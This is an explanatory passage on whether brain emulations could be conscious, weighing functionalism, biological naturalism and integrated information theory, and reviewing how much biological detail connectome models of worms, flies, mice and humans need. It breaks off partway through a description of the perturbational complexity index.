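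Neither example settles whether experience is more like rain or more like addition. Chalmers supports his side with a separate argument about the gradual replacement of neurons. Searle separately argues that computation depends on interpretation, because a physical process computes something only if an observer treats its states as symbols.

The philosopher Derek Shiller raises a similar problem, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). If someone could divide the water in a bucket into parts in any way they liked, those parts might briefly match the organisation of a brain. To avoid calling the bucket conscious, functionalists have to restrict what counts as a part. Shiller proposes, among other restrictions, that each part must play its role through its own causal powers. He argues that current artificial neural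 networks do not meet these restrictions, and it is unclear whether the memory cells that represent a simulated neuron would meet them.

### Seth on life, metabolism and prediction

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He allows that life need not be based on carbon. He gives reasons to doubt that a digital computer could be conscious but does not claim to prove that it couldn't.

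Some of his reasons concern computation. A digital computer applies rules to symbols one step at a time, and only the order of the steps matters, so a program that takes a year over each step performs the same computation as one that takes a nanosecond. Brains depend on exact timing, continuous voltages, electric fields and drifting chemicals. A computer can usually only approximate these. Consciousness might also depend on a function that, like the circulation of blood, isn't a computation.

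Like Cao, Seth argues that how the brain signals is hard to separate from how it stays alive. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) found that some spikes may protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging metabolic by-products. Other cells still receive such a spike as a signal, even if its function is to maintain the neuron that fired it.

Seth also draws on "mortal computation", an idea from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Ordinary software is immortal in the sense that it can outlast any machine that runs it, but this requires constant error correction, which uses energy. Seth argues that brains are too efficient to use energy this way, so whatever they compute is probably inseparable from their tissue. He compares brains to circuits that the researcher Adrian Thompson evolved on programmable chips. Some worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and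 others worked only at a particular room temperature.

This is a good reason to expect that copying a brain will be difficult, but a weaker reason to think a copy would be unconscious. Someone willing to pay for the extra energy could simulate Thompson's circuit together with its power supply and the temperature of the room.

Seth's positive case starts from the idea that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and uses the errors to improve its guesses. It also predicts signals from inside the body, such as heartbeat and temperature, and uses these predictions to keep the body within survivable limits. Seth thinks emotion and the basic feeling of being alive come from this regulation. The regulation extends down to single cells, which have to keep rebuilding themselves, so he sees no clear line between the mind and the processes that keep the body alive. His essay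 *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) concludes that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation".

The roadmap's levels from 6 onward include metabolism, but if a simulated cell runs out of simulated energy, the processor keeps running on mains electricity. If metabolism matters only because it changes what neurons do, a sufficiently detailed emulation could reproduce its effects. Seth's argument depends on the claim that metabolism matters because a living thing must actually keep itself from breaking down. More detail wouldn't help in that case, and the claim is much harder to test.

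Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Software can predict, for example. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, argues that minimal systems and hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Observation alone cannot show whether consciousness depends on being alive, having evolved or containing carbon, because every being known to be conscious has all three features. Bacteria are alive and regulate themselves too, so life alone is probably not enough, and whatever else is needed might be something a computer could have.

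### Milinkovic and Aru on inseparable levels

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru accept that brains compute but deny that this computation can be separated from the brain's physical material. They call this view biological computationalism. According to SciTechDaily's *The Brain's Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness*, their paper appeared in *Neuroscience & Biobehavioral Reviews* in December 2025.

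The NESS (2025), a site run by American sceptics, summarises two of the main claims behind this view. The first is that the brain combines discrete events with continuous change. Each spike alters the chemical gradients and voltage fields around it, and these affect later spikes. The second is that the brain is "scale-inseparable", meaning that no algorithm runs on top of its hardware as a program runs on a computer.

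If they are right, the usual way of choosing a level of detail is mistaken. A model at level 4 of the roadmap replaces the chemistry inside each synapse with a simple rule. If that chemistry and the network's activity keep changing each other, any such rule may miss something. Moving down to level 5 or 6 might only reproduce the problem at a finer level of detail.

However, inseparable levels do not by themselves rule out a digital copy. Turbulence also lacks scale separation, yet engineers can simulate small turbulent flows by including the small eddies, which takes a great deal of computation. By the same reasoning, brain emulation would take vastly more computation but would still be possible in principle. To conclude that a digital copy would be unconscious, Milinkovic and Aru also need the premise that the physical dynamics must really be present, which they seem to accept. According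 to Research in Estonia (2026), anyone who wants synthetic consciousness must ask what kind of physical system has to exist, and the answer may be a new kind of machine.

The blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) compares the problem of digitizing continuous signals to digital music, where the conversion is good enough if it adds less error than analog systems already do. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the same standard to emulations.

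Whether the brain's levels can be separated is partly an empirical question. Seth describes new measures that can test for scale separation, which conventional computers have by design. If recordings showed that populations of neurons also had it, Milinkovic and Aru's position would be weaker.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole. Integrated information measures how much of this power would disappear if the system were split into separate parts. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

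1. Choose a set of physical units, such as neurons or logic gates, in their current state.
2. Work out how strongly that state constrains what the set's previous state could have been and what its next state will be.
3. Divide the set into parts and replace the connections that cross the division with noise.
4. Find the division that makes the least difference. The constraint lost there is the set's integrated information, φ.
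5. Repeat this for every overlapping set. Only the one with the highest φ counts as a conscious entity, which the theory calls a complex.

Two units that copy each other are integrated, because cutting the link in either direction changes what one of them does next. Two units that each repeat their own last state have a φ of zero, because there is no link between them to cut. A one-way chain also has a φ of zero, because its later units have no effect on the earlier ones. In one example in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), three connected units have a φ of 0.13 together, but two of them have 0.17 by themselves, so the pair is a complex and the trio is not.

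Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, argue that integrated information theory (IIT) explains some puzzling facts about brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but contributes nothing directly to consciousness. According to IIT, this is because its small modules work largely independently of one another, and people lose consciousness in widespread seizures because brain activity, though intense, becomes too uniform. The theory also inspired the perturbational complexity index, a measure of how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse.

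According to integrated information theory, the machine running a program has causal power, but the program itself does not. Tononi and Koch write that a simulated star does not bend space-time around the computer, and that for the same reason a simulated brain would not be conscious. The computer is a physical object, so they apply the theory to its transistors. Each digital circuit element connects to only a few others, whereas a cortical neuron typically has thousands of synapses. Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny complexes, each with very little integrated information, whatever program it was running.

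### A 117-gate computer that simulates four gates

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on systems small enough to analyse. They compared a network of simple on-off units with a basic computer that stores its program in memory. In the version that Tononi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Only what exists can cause*, the network has four logic gates and the computer has 117.

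The computer reproduces everything the four gates do, but φ for its 117 gates as a whole is zero. On this theory, the small network would have a trace of experience that the computer simulating it would lack. Findlay and colleagues show that the result holds whichever function the computer simulates. They conclude that a computer might simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the brain's neurons, without having human experience. Extending the result from 117 gates to the billions of transistors in a real processor is an extrapolation, because nobody can calculate φ for anything that large.

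A functionalist can reply that the computer does preserve the network's organisation. It stores a value for each simulated gate, and changing one value changes others later, just as in the original. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that a simulation with the same intrinsic structure as a brain would share its consciousness. Supporters of IIT answer that the stored values never act on each other directly. The processor reads one, calculates and writes another, so the physical connections are nothing like those in the network.

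Chalmers and the supporters of IIT therefore disagree about what counts as a part of a system, and about when one part acts on another. They might agree about simpler cases, such as three circuits described in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that could each open a tollbooth after eight coins. All three go through the same sequence of overall states, but their units interact differently, so IIT assigns them different causal structures. Chalmers could also say they differ in organisation as he defines it.

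### How the theory chooses a grain

Functionalists have to choose the grain at which to describe a system, but in IIT the physical system determines it. The correct grain is the one with the highest φ among all the ways of grouping fine units into coarser ones and all the possible time steps.

Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) argue in *Can the macro beat the micro?* that a system can have more integrated information at a coarser grain than at the finest one, even though the finest grain includes every detail. They had earlier shown the same for effective information, a simpler measure of how much a system's present state constrains its past and future.

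For example, suppose a system has four possible states. From states 1, 2 or 3, it jumps at random to one of those three. Once in state 4, it stays there. If all four starting states are equally likely, knowing the present state gives about 0.81 bits of information about the next one. We can also treat states 1 to 3 as a single state, A, and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B to B, so if both are equally likely, the present state gives 1 bit of information about the next. The coarser description has more causal power because it ignores differences that have no reliable effect.

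Tononi and Koch suggest that the right grain for a brain might be neurons or small groups of neurons, over about a hundred milliseconds, rather than parts of neurons or whole brain regions. If so, a physical copy would not need to reproduce every molecule.

Analyzing an ordinary computer at a different grain probably would not make it count as conscious under IIT 4.0. For example, the memory cells for each simulated neuron could not be grouped into one large unit, because the units of a complex must themselves satisfy the theory's requirements, including integration. Memory cells that merely hold numbers for a processor would not meet them.

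### Neuromorphic hardware

Engineers build neuromorphic chips to resemble nervous systems more closely than ordinary processors do. Some of these chips send spikes between components, and others use continuous voltages. In principle, a neuromorphic copy of a brain could have a separate physical circuit for every neuron and a physical connection for every synapse.

IIT could give a different answer for a neuromorphic device. *The Problem with Phi*, which criticises the theory, reports that Tononi and Koch would consider such a device conscious if its connections and dynamics were similar to a brain's, but not an equivalent emulation on a conventional computer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says the same of a silicon brain with the right causal structure. A chip described as neuromorphic may not have that structure. Some chips save space by using one digital circuit to update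 many neurons in turn, which makes their causal structure more like an ordinary computer's.

Seth considers artificial consciousness more plausible as machines become more brain-like or lifelike. He thinks neuromorphic hardware may make what a system does depend more on what it is made of, but a chip with realistic spikes still would not have to keep itself alive. Searle would ask whether the chip duplicated the brain's causal powers, but he never specified which powers those are.

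### Doubts about integrated information theory

In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the theory attributes consciousness to absurdly simple machines. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If n of these gates form a square grid, the grid's integrated information is roughly the square root of n. A grid of a million gates would score about 1,000, and larger grids would score higher without limit, though they would do nothing interesting. The same gates in a line would score very low. Tononi accepts that the grid would be conscious. As with the small network argument, the reader has to choose between the theory and intuition.

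Another criticism, the unfolding argument, is that reports could never show that IIT is right about feedback. For any network with feedback, someone could in principle build a larger one-way network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least for a limited time. Under IIT, the one-way network has a φ of zero, yet both networks would make identical reports in any experiment. Tononi and Koch accept that the two would behave alike. They propose testing the theory first on people, for example during sleep or under anaesthesia, and extending it to machines only if it does well.

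In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a test that supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory had helped to design, after agreeing on what each theory predicted. The researchers recorded brain activity from 256 people as they looked at pictures of faces, objects and other shapes. Areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as a picture was visible, as IIT predicted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony between those areas that IIT also predicted. The results fit workspace theory no better overall. The ignition it predicted when a picture disappeared was generally absent, and the prefrontal cortex carried only some of the information about what people saw.

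The results count against particular predictions about where and when activity should occur in human brains, but they do not refute either theory as a whole or decide between them. Nobody calculated φ for the participants' brains, and the experiment did not test a computer, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a digital copy would be conscious.

### Copying and resetting

Software also differs from brains in that its owner can copy it, restore it from a backup or run it again from the same starting point. In a 2013 essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson asked whether this might matter. Quantum mechanics forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's choices depended on such states in the brain, no scan could capture everything relevant, and no copy would be certain to act as the original did. Aaronson presented this as a speculation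 that future evidence could refute.

Taylor Belrose, a former AI interpretability researcher, goes much further in *AIs are not people* (2026), arguing that programmable machines cannot be conscious because abstract programs control them completely, and anyone can copy those programs perfectly. Belrose contrasts them with living things, which organise themselves and are changed irreversibly by their experiences. Belrose also thinks history matters, as it does in telling a real banknote from a perfect forgery.

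The fact that something can be copied does not seem to prevent it from having experiences. If someone invented a perfect scanner for human bodies tomorrow, people would not stop feeling pain. Being resettable does not seem to rule out experience either, because a patient could suffer during an operation even if a drug erased the memory of it. Connecting an emulation to a random number source would make its exact course impossible to repeat, but few people would expect this to make it conscious.

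The argument from history applies less clearly to emulations than to other software because, although engineers design the computer, a living person's development produced the organisation that the emulation copies. Belrose also warns that AIs with legal rights would soon outnumber humans, which may be a reason for caution about granting rights but isn't evidence about whether machines feel anything.

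### Why more detailed software makes no difference

The table applies Searle's view, Seth's view and IIT to four possible systems. A "no" under IIT means the system as a whole would not be conscious, though tiny parts of the hardware might be.

| System | Searle | Seth | IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural mass model on an ordinary computer | No | Very unlikely | No |
| Molecule-by-molecule emulation on an ordinary computer | No | Very unlikely | No |
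| Neuromorphic copy with a physical circuit for each neuron | Only if it has the brain's causal powers | More plausible, especially if it is also lifelike | Yes, if its causal structure is similar enough |
| Artificial organism that maintains itself | Only if it has the brain's causal powers | More plausible still | Depends on its causal structure |

The first two rows are the same in every column, although their systems are at nearly opposite ends of the roadmap. A modeller who accepts any of these views has no reason to think that a more detailed program is more likely to be conscious, and would have to consider the machine running it instead. If IIT is correct, moving an emulation from an ordinary computer to suitable neuromorphic hardware could create a conscious mind, and moving it back could end that mind, without changing the emulation's behaviour.

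## How much biological detail a working copy needs

People who disagree about digital consciousness can agree that a working copy of a brain has to do what the brain does. Neuroscientists do not know how much biological detail that requires. The wiring might be nearly enough, or a copy might also need the shapes of the neurons, the other cells around them, and the chemicals that drift between neurons. The best evidence comes from animals whose nervous systems are small enough to map completely.

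### The worm

Researchers published the first wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986 and have since made about ten that are roughly complete. Nobody has turned any of them into a model that crawls, searches for food, sleeps and learns as a worm does.

A connectome shows where neurons connect but not how they affect each other, which is much of the difficulty. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm, from ion channels to muscles. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm had to use values from other species. In the version they describe, the simulated neurons drive a simulated body but receive no signals back from it, so the model can crawl but cannot respond to anything it meets.

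Recordings of activity across the whole nervous system would help fill the gaps, but they are scarce. One team imaged about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each and captured about half of the 300 neurons, at fewer than two images per second.

Copying one worm's wiring exactly may matter less than it seems, because two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections and both still crawl well.

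Randi and colleagues (2023) tested how well the wiring diagram predicts where signals go. They used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the diagram. Some neurons affected others without a direct connection, by releasing neuropeptides, small molecules that spread through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. Some of these effects appeared in less than a second, although neuropeptides are usually thought to work slowly. The measured map of influences also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did.

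The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and biochemists have found 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no worm simulation that includes them. A modeller could add them without simulating molecules, by adding a second diagram that lists which neurons release each peptide and which can detect it.

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, connects a worm's brain, body and surroundings in a loop. It has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. Its body has 96 muscles and moves through simulated fluid. Like a real worm, it zigzags towards the source of an attractive chemical.

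It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the biological detail. The modellers checked five neurons against electrical recordings and set the others according to their function. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in real worms, without strictly requiring each synapse to match its real neurotransmitter. The correlations were still typically off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a mean squared error of 0.076). Removing the neurons' branches or their connections disrupted the activity and impaired forward movement. But the modellers had tuned the rest of the model with those parts in place, so a simpler model tuned from scratch might have crawled just as well.

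### A fly brain made of point neurons

Shiu and colleagues (2024) took nearly the opposite approach with the adult fruit fly. They included more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses from a complete connectome, but made every neuron a point neuron whose voltage drifts back to a resting value between inputs. The input to neuron i at time t is roughly

W Σⱼ sⱼ nᵢⱼ aⱼ(t)

- nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, counted from the connectome.
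- sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, which depends on its predicted neurotransmitter.
- aⱼ(t) reflects neuron j's recent spikes, each of which produces a brief pulse.
- W is a single number that sets the strength of every synapse in the brain.

Every synapse in the model has the same strength, W, so a connection with 20 synapses is four times as strong as one with five, wherever it is. W was the only number the modellers fitted. They stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second, then chose W so that a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

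The researchers used the fitted model to predict the results of other experiments on how flies feed and groom their antennae. They compared predictions about which neurons would respond to a taste or a touch with recordings from those neurons. They compared predictions about which neurons a behaviour needs, or which could trigger it when activated alone, with the behaviour of flies whose neurons had been silenced or activated. About 91 percent of the 164 predictions were correct. The model also suggested that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

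The model had only one adjustable number, so its accuracy could not have come from flexible fitting. The result is good evidence that wiring, together with whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, explains much of what these circuits do. But the percentage alone does not show how much. For example, if most of the correct answers were "this neuron has no effect", always guessing "no effect" would also score well.

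The tests also covered only circuits in which a stimulus leads fairly directly to an action. Neurons in the model are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting a neuron that nothing is exciting has no visible effect. In a living fly, many neurons fire spontaneously, and inhibition can make them fire less. Nobody has yet simulated a fly brain with all its neurons active at their normal resting levels. The model also leaves out gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons, and treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation.

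Philip Shiu, the model's lead author, also co-wrote the 2025 report that describes it, so the report's favourable account is not independent.

### Eon's virtual fly and the 91 percent figure

Shiu is now head of engineering at Eon Systems, a company that hopes to emulate a mouse brain and eventually a human one. In March 2026, Eon released videos of a virtual fly that walks, feeds and grooms itself. In a post from 8 March, reproduced by TechYes, chief executive Michael Andregg wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." But two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly a work in progress.

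The blog post *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly v2, an existing model of a fly's body. When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar or dust collects on its antennae, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. A few of the brain model's outputs then direct the body.

The connection from brain to body is the weakest part of Eon's simulated fly. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Andregg says Eon could not trace the motor neurons because the scan behind the connectome did not include the fly's body. Eon instead used brain activity known to accompany certain movements. The brain model may therefore only select an action, such as walking, while other software works out how to move the six legs.

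Zanichelli and colleagues describe earlier versions of NeuroMechFly that walked with a normal gait and followed scent trails around obstacles, using fairly simple controllers instead of a realistic brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* also describes an earlier demonstration that looked much like Eon's but involved no connectome.

The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to join the parts. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told the magazine that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon could test this by scrambling the connectome and repeating the training. If the fly then walked and groomed as well as before, the real wiring could not be producing the behaviour.

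Outsiders could not run this test when the videos appeared. The Decoder reported that Eon had published the code for the 2024 brain model but not for its new link to the body. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly was "not a full blown copy". Carboncopies, an organisation that supports brain emulation research, responded to the publicity by calling for agreed definitions and criteria for success.

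Some press reports said that the virtual fly behaved like a real one 91 percent of the time. Perfil, an Argentine news outlet, wrote that this figure came from comparing the simulation's behaviour with laboratory experiments. It almost certainly comes from the 164 predictions in the 2024 paper. The brain model had no body at the time, so it had no movements to compare with a fly's. Perfil also wrote that the behaviour was not learned and emerged directly from the wiring, which conflicts with The Transmitter's account of how Eon trained it.

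### Large models of mouse and human brains

No one has yet mapped the connectome of a mouse, which has about 70 million neurons, so modellers have to infer most of the wiring. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss project that worked mainly on rats, built a model of 36 cubic millimetres of cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It filled the space with computer-generated neurons, connected them where their branches came close together, and then removed connections until their density looked right. The neurons have detailed shapes and ion channels, but the wiring is only one of many possible arrangements with realistic statistics. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised the project for this.

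The Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex (Billeh and colleagues, 2020) is smaller, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. Its modellers compared it with recordings from mice watching moving stripes. They also used it to predict features of the cortex's wiring, some of which independent experiments later confirmed. But Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) found that the model did not match the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of cortex. They improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. The original model had reproduced the firing of individual neurons reasonably well despite getting some of the causes wrong.

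In 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The run showed that a computer can handle a detailed model of this size, but not that the model predicts what a mouse's cortex does.

Human-scale models simplify much more. The Digital Twin Brain, from Fudan University in Shanghai, is the 86-billion-neuron simulation that ran about 120 times slower than real time. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains that the researchers extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth as many as in a real brain.

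The scan divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each of which would contain about two million neurons on average. The model uses probabilities to decide which neurons in different cubes connect, so almost no neuron in the model has the same partners as its counterpart in the scanned brain. The researchers adjusted the settings until the simulated fMRI signals resembled real ones, and reached a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But fMRI averages over huge numbers of neurons, so a neural mass model with a tiny fraction of the parts might have matched the signals just as well.

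A Japanese simulation of the human cerebellum had 68 billion neurons but only about 80 synapses per neuron. The researchers tested it on a reflex that steadies the eyes. One important type of cell fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range of 20 to 100 found in various animals. Many incorrect models could pass a test with such a wide range.

Researchers at Jülich in Germany have prepared a still larger simulation for the JUPITER supercomputer. They reported in 2025 that their software could scale to about 20 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. The number of synapses per neuron would be much closer to reality, but nobody could give those synapses their real positions or strengths without a human connectome.

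### Comparing the models

The table compares some of these models on three of the 2025 report's seven scales and lists what each model's makers tested. The comparison is based on published descriptions of the models, not on the report's own scores.

| Model | Connectivity | Neurons covered | Neuron model | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | Worm connectome with fitted synapses | 136 of about 300 | Many compartments | Correlations between neurons, movement towards a chemical |
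| Shiu's fly brain | Complete connectome, strengths from synapse counts | About 127,400 of 130,000 to 140,000 | Point neurons | 164 predictions about feeding and grooming |
| Blue Brain's rat cortex | Inferred from where branches come close | 4.2 million, in part of the cortex | Many compartments | Spontaneous activity, responses to stimuli |
| Allen Institute's mouse visual cortex (2020) | Inferred from anatomy and recordings | About 230,000, in part of the cortex | Detailed neurons surrounded by point neurons | Responses to moving stripes |
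| Digital Twin Brain | Probabilities from MRI | 86 billion | Point neurons | fMRI signals, ratings of pictures |

The Digital Twin Brain has by far the most neurons and the least accurate wiring. Shiu's fly model comes closest to the report's definition of a minimal brain emulation. It uses a measured connectome and includes just over 90 percent of a fly's neurons, even by the higher estimate of the total. It probably falls short because the definition also requires diverse cell types, and the model's neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit.

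Zanichelli and colleagues rated 12 models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them. On their website, they describe the general pattern as strong modelling of connectivity but limited testing of behaviour. Most models also leave out neuromodulation.

### Evidence that more detail matters

Some of the best evidence against point neurons comes from attempts to imitate a single cell. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial neural networks to predict when a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the model, one hidden layer was enough. These receptors allow nearby inputs on a branch to strengthen each other, so the location of an input matters as well as its size.

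This suggests that a point neuron is a poor substitute for that cell. But a working brain model may not need all of the cell's complexity, because the networks had to predict individual spikes, and an animal's behaviour might not depend on every spike. Zanichelli and colleagues mention estimates that two to five compartments per neuron would be enough in many situations, far fewer than the most detailed models use.

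Neuromodulation is harder to leave out. Hungry flies often prefer cooler places than well-fed flies do. A fly's wiring probably changes little when it misses a meal, so a model with only fixed wiring would predict the same preference for hungry and well-fed flies and be wrong about one of them. Neuropeptides also help regulate aggression and sleep in flies.

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, can affect behaviour too. Mu and colleagues (2019) placed larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where their attempts to swim sometimes had no effect. After tens of seconds of failure, the fish stopped trying for a while. Calcium built up in a type of glial cell with each failed attempt, and these cells then suppressed swimming. The researchers confirmed this by destroying or activating the cells involved. A model of the fish's neurons alone, however detailed, would leave out the cells where the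 effect of repeated failure accumulates.

The findings about neuromodulators and glia show that models need more kinds of parts, but not necessarily smaller ones. A modeller might represent hunger with a few chemical concentrations, and the zebrafish's glia with a slow variable that rises after each failure. The evidence from single neurons, however, suggests that models may need to divide the neuron itself into smaller parts.

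### Evidence that less detail may be enough

Other evidence suggests that a working copy doesn't need exact values for many biological details. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. Hundreds of thousands of them produced a realistic rhythm, even though the strengths of their synapses and ion channels differed widely. Real animals vary in these properties too.

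But this also makes it harder to tell whether a model is correct. Marder's group later found that crab circuits with similar rhythms at ordinary temperatures broke down in different ways when heated. A modeller who compared only the rhythms at ordinary temperatures could not have known which model fit a particular crab.

Very simple models can also make good predictions when they have the right wiring. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of a larval zebrafish's brain that holds the eyes in position. Their model represented each neuron by its firing rate alone and derived the connection strengths from synapse counts. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. But holding the eyes still is a simple task and may need less detail than most of what a brain does.

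Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, also without spikes. They took the wiring from connectomes and used gene activity to work out which synapses excite and which inhibit. They then set the remaining values by training the model to detect motion in film clips. The simulated neurons developed several known properties of real ones, such as responding most strongly to movement in a particular direction. These results depended strongly on the real wiring and on giving each synapse the correct sign. For this task, whether a synapse excites or inhibits seems to have mattered more than the detailed shape of the neuron.

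### How well wiring predicts activity

All of these successes relied on more than wiring. Shiu used predicted neurotransmitters and a calibration experiment, Vishwanathan used earlier studies of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and Lappalainen trained the model on a task. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to infer function directly from structure. But the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, which suggests that better images could supply some of the missing values.

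Recordings of neural activity alone are not enough to build a working copy either. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on activity from 284 worms, without using a connectome. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

A better comparison may soon be possible in larval zebrafish. The ZAPBench benchmark contains about two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish, and models must use 10 seconds of that activity to predict the next 30. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the same fish's connectome in about a year. Researchers could then compare predictions made with and without the connectome to measure how much it helps.

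### Removing one detail at a time

Arguments about detail often compare models of different animals, built by different teams and tested in different ways. A controlled test would start with one very detailed model and remove one kind of detail at a time:

1. Build the most detailed model that the data allow. Fit it to recordings, including some made while researchers activate or silence neurons.
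2. Set aside the results of other perturbations, such as silencing different neurons, giving a drug or raising the temperature.
3. Remove one detail. For example, replace compartment neurons with point neurons, delete the neuropeptides or stop the synapses from changing.
4. Fit the reduced model again from scratch, with the same data and the same amount of effort.
5. Compare how well both models predict the perturbations that were set aside.

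After removing part of a model, researchers need to fit the model again. Otherwise, the reduced model might fail only because its other settings were chosen to work with the missing part, as may have happened when BAAIWorm's branches were removed.

The perturbations are just as important, because many incorrect models can reproduce normal activity. Suppose the full model correctly predicts the effects of 80 out of 100 new perturbations. If it gets 79 right without glia and 55 right without neuropeptides, the neuropeptides matter much more for those predictions. The difference between 80 and 79 might be chance, so researchers would need to know how much the results vary when they repeat an experiment on the same animal or a different one.

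Removing details one at a time could miss some that matter. If glia and neuropeptides can each compensate for the loss of the other, removing one might make little difference while removing both ruins the model. Testing every combination of seven details would take 128 models, so researchers would probably have to choose the combinations most likely to matter.

The worm is the most practical place to start. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed working out how every neuron in *C. elegans* responds to its inputs by perturbing them systematically, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. A fly has nearly 20 billion pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, which is too many to test. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) point out that only about 0.01 percent of these pairs form synapses, which would leave about two million to study. But this shortcut assumes that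 neurons with no synapses between them have little direct effect on each other, and Randi's results show that this can be false in worms. Studying only the pairs with synapses would also bias a test of neuropeptides, because it would leave out many of the pairs they affect.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating the brain of an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Knowing which details to leave out could save much more at larger scales. Simulating a point neuron takes about 4 to 40 calculations per millisecond of brain time, while a neuron with realistic ion channels takes hundreds or more than a thousand, even before being divided into compartments.

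How much biological detail a model needs would depend on what it is supposed to do. Plasticity, for example, might make no difference in a ten-second test but be essential in a test of memory. Results from flies might not apply to mammals, whose neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes.

Such a test would help people who accept Chalmers's argument choose the level of detail at which to copy the brain's functions. By itself, it would show only how much detail an emulation needs to reproduce behaviour, not how much it needs to have experiences.

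## Whether matching brain signals or behaviour is evidence of experience

No instrument can detect experience directly, whether in a brain model or in a person. Doctors face this difficulty with patients who have emerged from a coma but cannot speak or move on purpose, some of whom are conscious. Neuroscientists have therefore looked for brain signals that separate conscious people from unconscious ones, and coarse models can now reproduce several of these signals. That could be evidence that the models have experiences, or it could mean only that the modellers built them to match the signals.

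### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse. Casali and ten co-authors (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, started from the idea that a conscious brain is both integrated, so that its areas affect one another, and differentiated, so that they do not all do the same thing. They calculate the index in five steps:

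1. Stimulate a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse from a coil held against the head.
2. Record the brain's electrical response with EEG for about 300 milliseconds. Repeat this for 150 to 250 pulses and average the results, so that activity unrelated to the pulse largely cancels out.
3. Binarise the response. Software estimates where in the cortex the signals came from, then marks each place at each moment with a 1 if the response is statistically significant and a 0 if it is not. The result is a large table of 1s and 0s, with a row for each place and a column for each moment.
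4. Compress the table, using an algorithm that counts how many different pieces it takes to rebuild it.
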